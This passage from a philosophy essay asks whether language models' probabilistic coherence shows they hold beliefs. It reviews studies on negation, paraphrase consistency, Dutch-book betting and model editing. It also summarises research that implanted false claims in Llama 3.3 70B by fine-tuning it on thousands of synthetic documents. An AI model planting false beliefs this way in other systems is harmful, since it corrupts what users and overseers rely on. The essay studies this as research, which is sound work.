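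They measured the probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, in two ways. First they compared the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next token, a method much like the shortcut that Hofweber and colleagues accept for measuring credence. On this measure, the sum of the two probabilities in a pair differed from 1 by 0.293 on average, and in 196 pairs the model gave "no" the higher probability both times. For the label meaning that the premise proves the hypothesis, the model gave an average probability of 0.11 that the label applied and 0.42 that it did not. Given the first figure, coherence requires the second to be 0.89.

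The researchers then asked the model to write down its probabilities. These missed by only 0.122, and the mistakes mostly went the other way, with "yes" to both questions in 47 pairs and "no" to both in 10. So anyone who wants to know this model's credences has to choose between two measurements that err in opposite directions. Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, missed by only 0.064. But when the researchers asked it about the three labels one at a time, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average.

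Li and colleagues switched off the reasoning that Qwen can write out before it answers, and a model that reasons first can do far better. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the same questions that 553 Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Some asked how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win a particular state. The sum of people's probabilities for the two candidates differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. The model committed the conjunction fallacy, the mistake people make about Linda the bank teller, in 18.8 percent of the relevant judgments, compared with 58.5 percent for people.

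GPT-5 had some help with the first task. The researchers included its seven most recent answers with each new question, and they asked the six questions about single states first. When it reached the second candidate in a state, it could see its answer for the first and only had to subtract. People also answered these questions close together, but they often didn't subtract.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning should not change the answer either. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions and found conflicting answers in up to 47 percent of its sets of paraphrases. Some recent models look more consistent on one very small test. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, ten moral cases in two wordings each. Every model reached the same verdict for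 both wordings in at least nine cases.

In *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) tested whether general sensitivity to wording could explain language models' trouble with negation. They gave three small models statements such as "the token is red" and "the token is blue", where the token had to be one or the other. Switching to the opposite statement disturbed the probabilities two to ten times as much as a paraphrase did, so general sensitivity to wording is not enough to explain the failures, at least in these models.

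### Betting against a model

Some incoherence shows up only when we compare three or more answers. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests for it using Bruno de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is incoherent if and only if someone could place bets at those odds and profit whatever happens. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book. The researchers asked 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Claude and Gemini, how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee.

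In one especially incoherent case, with returns measured in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, the answers included these three:

- The return will be between -1 and 0: 0.4000.
- The return will be between 0 and 1: 0.3833.
- The return will be between -1 and 1: 0.8167.

The first two ranges make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A bettor could exploit this if each probability were the price in dollars of a ticket that pays $1 when the return falls in that range. The bettor would buy a third of a ticket for each narrow range and sell a third of a ticket for the wide one.

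| Bet | Paid or received now | Payout if between -1 and 0 | Payout if between 0 and 1 | Payout otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1/3 of "-1 to 0" | -0.1333 | +0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 1/3 of "0 to 1" | -0.1278 | 0 | +0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell 1/3 of "-1 to 1" | +0.2722 | -0.3333 | -0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | +0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor keeps about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does. The same figure measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. Raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount would make them coherent, and no smaller set of changes would.

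When the bettor was limited to one whole ticket in total, the average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 19.9 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

Andrews and Sarkar normally put each question to a model in a separate session. When they instead gave GPT-OSS-120B all 14 questions about a stock at once, its incoherence almost disappeared. Adding an irrelevant remark to the separate questions, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", usually increased the incoherence, in some cases about tenfold. Chance explains little of the incoherence, because 95 percent of the model's answers stayed exactly the same when the researchers asked each question five times.

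### Whether a change carries over

Coherence also requires a believer who changes her mind about one thing to revise the beliefs that depend on it. If Ann learns that the corner shop has moved across town, she should stop expecting to buy milk on the corner.

In an early test of this kind, reported in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) trained a small model from scratch on sentences about a partly invented world, where a person's university made some occupations more likely than others. They also built an ideal Bayesian reasoner, a program that drew its probabilities from the same sentences and updated them by the laws of probability. Then they changed single facts. When they changed one woman's university, the ideal reasoner's best guess about her occupation went from Hollywood producer to politician. The edited model learned the new university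 but did not switch its answer to politician. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed a related answer in this way, the model gave the right related answer only 1 percent of the time.

The model had just 83 million parameters, and the researchers edited it by briefly training it on a single sentence. Hofweber and colleagues add that an edit like this comes from outside the model and is not a response to evidence. But they think norms of coherence still apply to the result. If a surgeon changed one of Ann's beliefs, we couldn't blame her for the change, but she would still have to deal with any conflict between the new belief and her old ones.

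Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) later used larger models and a much more thorough method. In *Believe It or Not*, they implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 computer-generated documents per claim, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers then set tasks in which the claim mattered but didn't come up directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. The model's answers mostly fitted the falsehood, except with the most absurd claims.

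Most of the implanted claims also survived when a second model argued against them for four turns. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, giving the model more time to reason made almost no difference. Stating a false claim in the prompt worked less well. The model used the claim in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports that special training makes prompts more effective, but that models still abandon the claims under repeated pushback.

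This is a big improvement on 1 percent, but the two experiments differ in more than model size. Hase and colleagues' model had one sentence to learn from, whereas Llama had thousands of documents describing a world in which the claim was true, including some of the claim's consequences. Llama may therefore have learned some of those consequences directly rather than inferring them. Even so, the oven code and the maintenance estimate are hard to explain unless the same information influenced both.

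The absurd claims had less consistent effects. After training on documents that said gravity follows an inverse cube law (the true law is inverse square), the model used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated the same law, it identified the law as false.

### Lapses between conversations

These may be ordinary lapses, since people contradict themselves too. But many of the tests put each question to the model in a new conversation, with no record of its earlier answers. To test Ann the same way, we would have to ask her about the shop, erase her memory of the question, and then ask her again in different words. Her answers might still conflict. She might rely on the posted hours when she plans her shopping and on a neighbor's complaints when a visitor asks where to buy milk, without comparing the two.

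Another explanation is that the conflicting answers express different points of view. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Hase and colleagues similarly raise the possibility that a model expresses the beliefs of different agents in different contexts. If so, the conflicts are not lapses, and they may be no more irrational than a disagreement between two customers about when the shop closes. They would differ in kind from human lapses, because both of Ann's conflicting answers are her own.

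The betting experiment gives this explanation only limited support. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answer to the same question, so it wasn't choosing among views at random. A different wording could still call up a different person's view, but a remark about a phone battery doesn't seem to point to anyone's view of the stock market. People's estimates also drift toward irrelevant numbers they have just seen, and we still treat those estimates as their own. The model's answers also became almost coherent when it was given all the questions together, as we would expect if it had failed to connect them before.

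A clearer difference is that Ann normally remembers a correction, whereas a chatbot with fixed weights and no record of the conversation is likely to make the same mistake next time. This may not matter much on the version of the conformity thesis that requires only a disposition to correct clashes, because a person with severe amnesia can have that disposition too. But the lack of memory makes it harder to say that the model holds one coherent set of beliefs across conversations.

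### What each thesis makes of the results

The strictest conformity version, which requires exact coherence, would deny beliefs to every model in these studies. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated probabilities from models' internal states. For every model and subject tested, those probabilities met all of the paper's conditions for coherence in at most 0.206 percent of cases. But this version would also deny beliefs to people, whose answers about the election were not exactly coherent either.

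An overall threshold has to be low enough for people to pass, so GPT-5, which was more coherent than people on the same questions, would pass too. Other models are harder to judge because the result depends on how we measure their coherence. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, might pass on the probabilities it writes and fail on its token probabilities. A defender of the conformity version could reply that we should use whichever measurement better predicts what the model goes on to do. That seems sensible, but then a coherence score can't show whether a model has beliefs until we know what the model does with the probabilities.

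The gravity example shows the difference between two forms of the conformity version. Wedgwood thinks each belief requires some rationality in the use of the concepts involved. If he is right, the model may have no belief about how gravity works, because it uses the false law in one task and rejects it in another. If only overall coherence matters, the model could have a badly confused belief about gravity, as long as enough of its other states fit together.

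On the subjection version and the consequence view, incoherence never rules out belief. If an incoherent model is under rational norms, it has beliefs and some of them are irrational. If it isn't, it has no beliefs, and would have none even if its answers were coherent. We can't tell from the scores whether a model is under rational norms.

Hofweber and colleagues suggest testing whether the norms have any effect by training models on text whose coherence the researchers control. They report that in their work with Hase, the model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent the training text was, and they take this largely as a sign that rational norms are effective. But a model that only copied the patterns in its text would also become less coherent as the text did. A model that was more coherent than its text would be better evidence, though even that would show only that something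 had made the model coherent, not that it was obligated to be.

On the evaluative reading, a coherence score only assesses a model. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to its beliefs in any meaningful sense. A low score is a good reason not to rely on a model's forecasts, but it doesn't settle whether the model believes them. The experiments on implanted claims are more useful to a defender of this reading, because they test part of belief's functional role. If one piece of information guides both the oven code and the maintenance estimate, then some state of the model does some of what beliefs do, whether or not anyone thinks it should.

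### Coherence without belief

High coherence doesn't establish belief either. Li and colleagues point out that a program could pass every one of their tests by answering 1/3 whenever they asked whether a label applied and 2/3 whenever they asked whether it didn't. It would be perfectly coherent without having read the text. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 percent tomorrow would be coherent too.

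Researchers can also easily add coherence from outside. Imel and Qi did this by asking a model about both a statement and its opposite, subtracting the second answer from 1, and averaging the result with the first answer. If the answers are 0.11 and 0.42, this gives (0.11 + 0.58) / 2, or 0.345, for the statement and 0.655 for its opposite. The two results always add up to 1, but it would be very strange if a system with no beliefs acquired some because a researcher averaged its answers.

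The conformity version is compatible with all of this, since it makes coherence necessary for belief but need not make it sufficient. Those who give coherence a larger role, such as interpretationists, can require it of the system's behavior as a whole. The program that always answers 1/3 or 2/3 does nothing else with those numbers, whereas the false baking temperature also appeared in the code for an oven.
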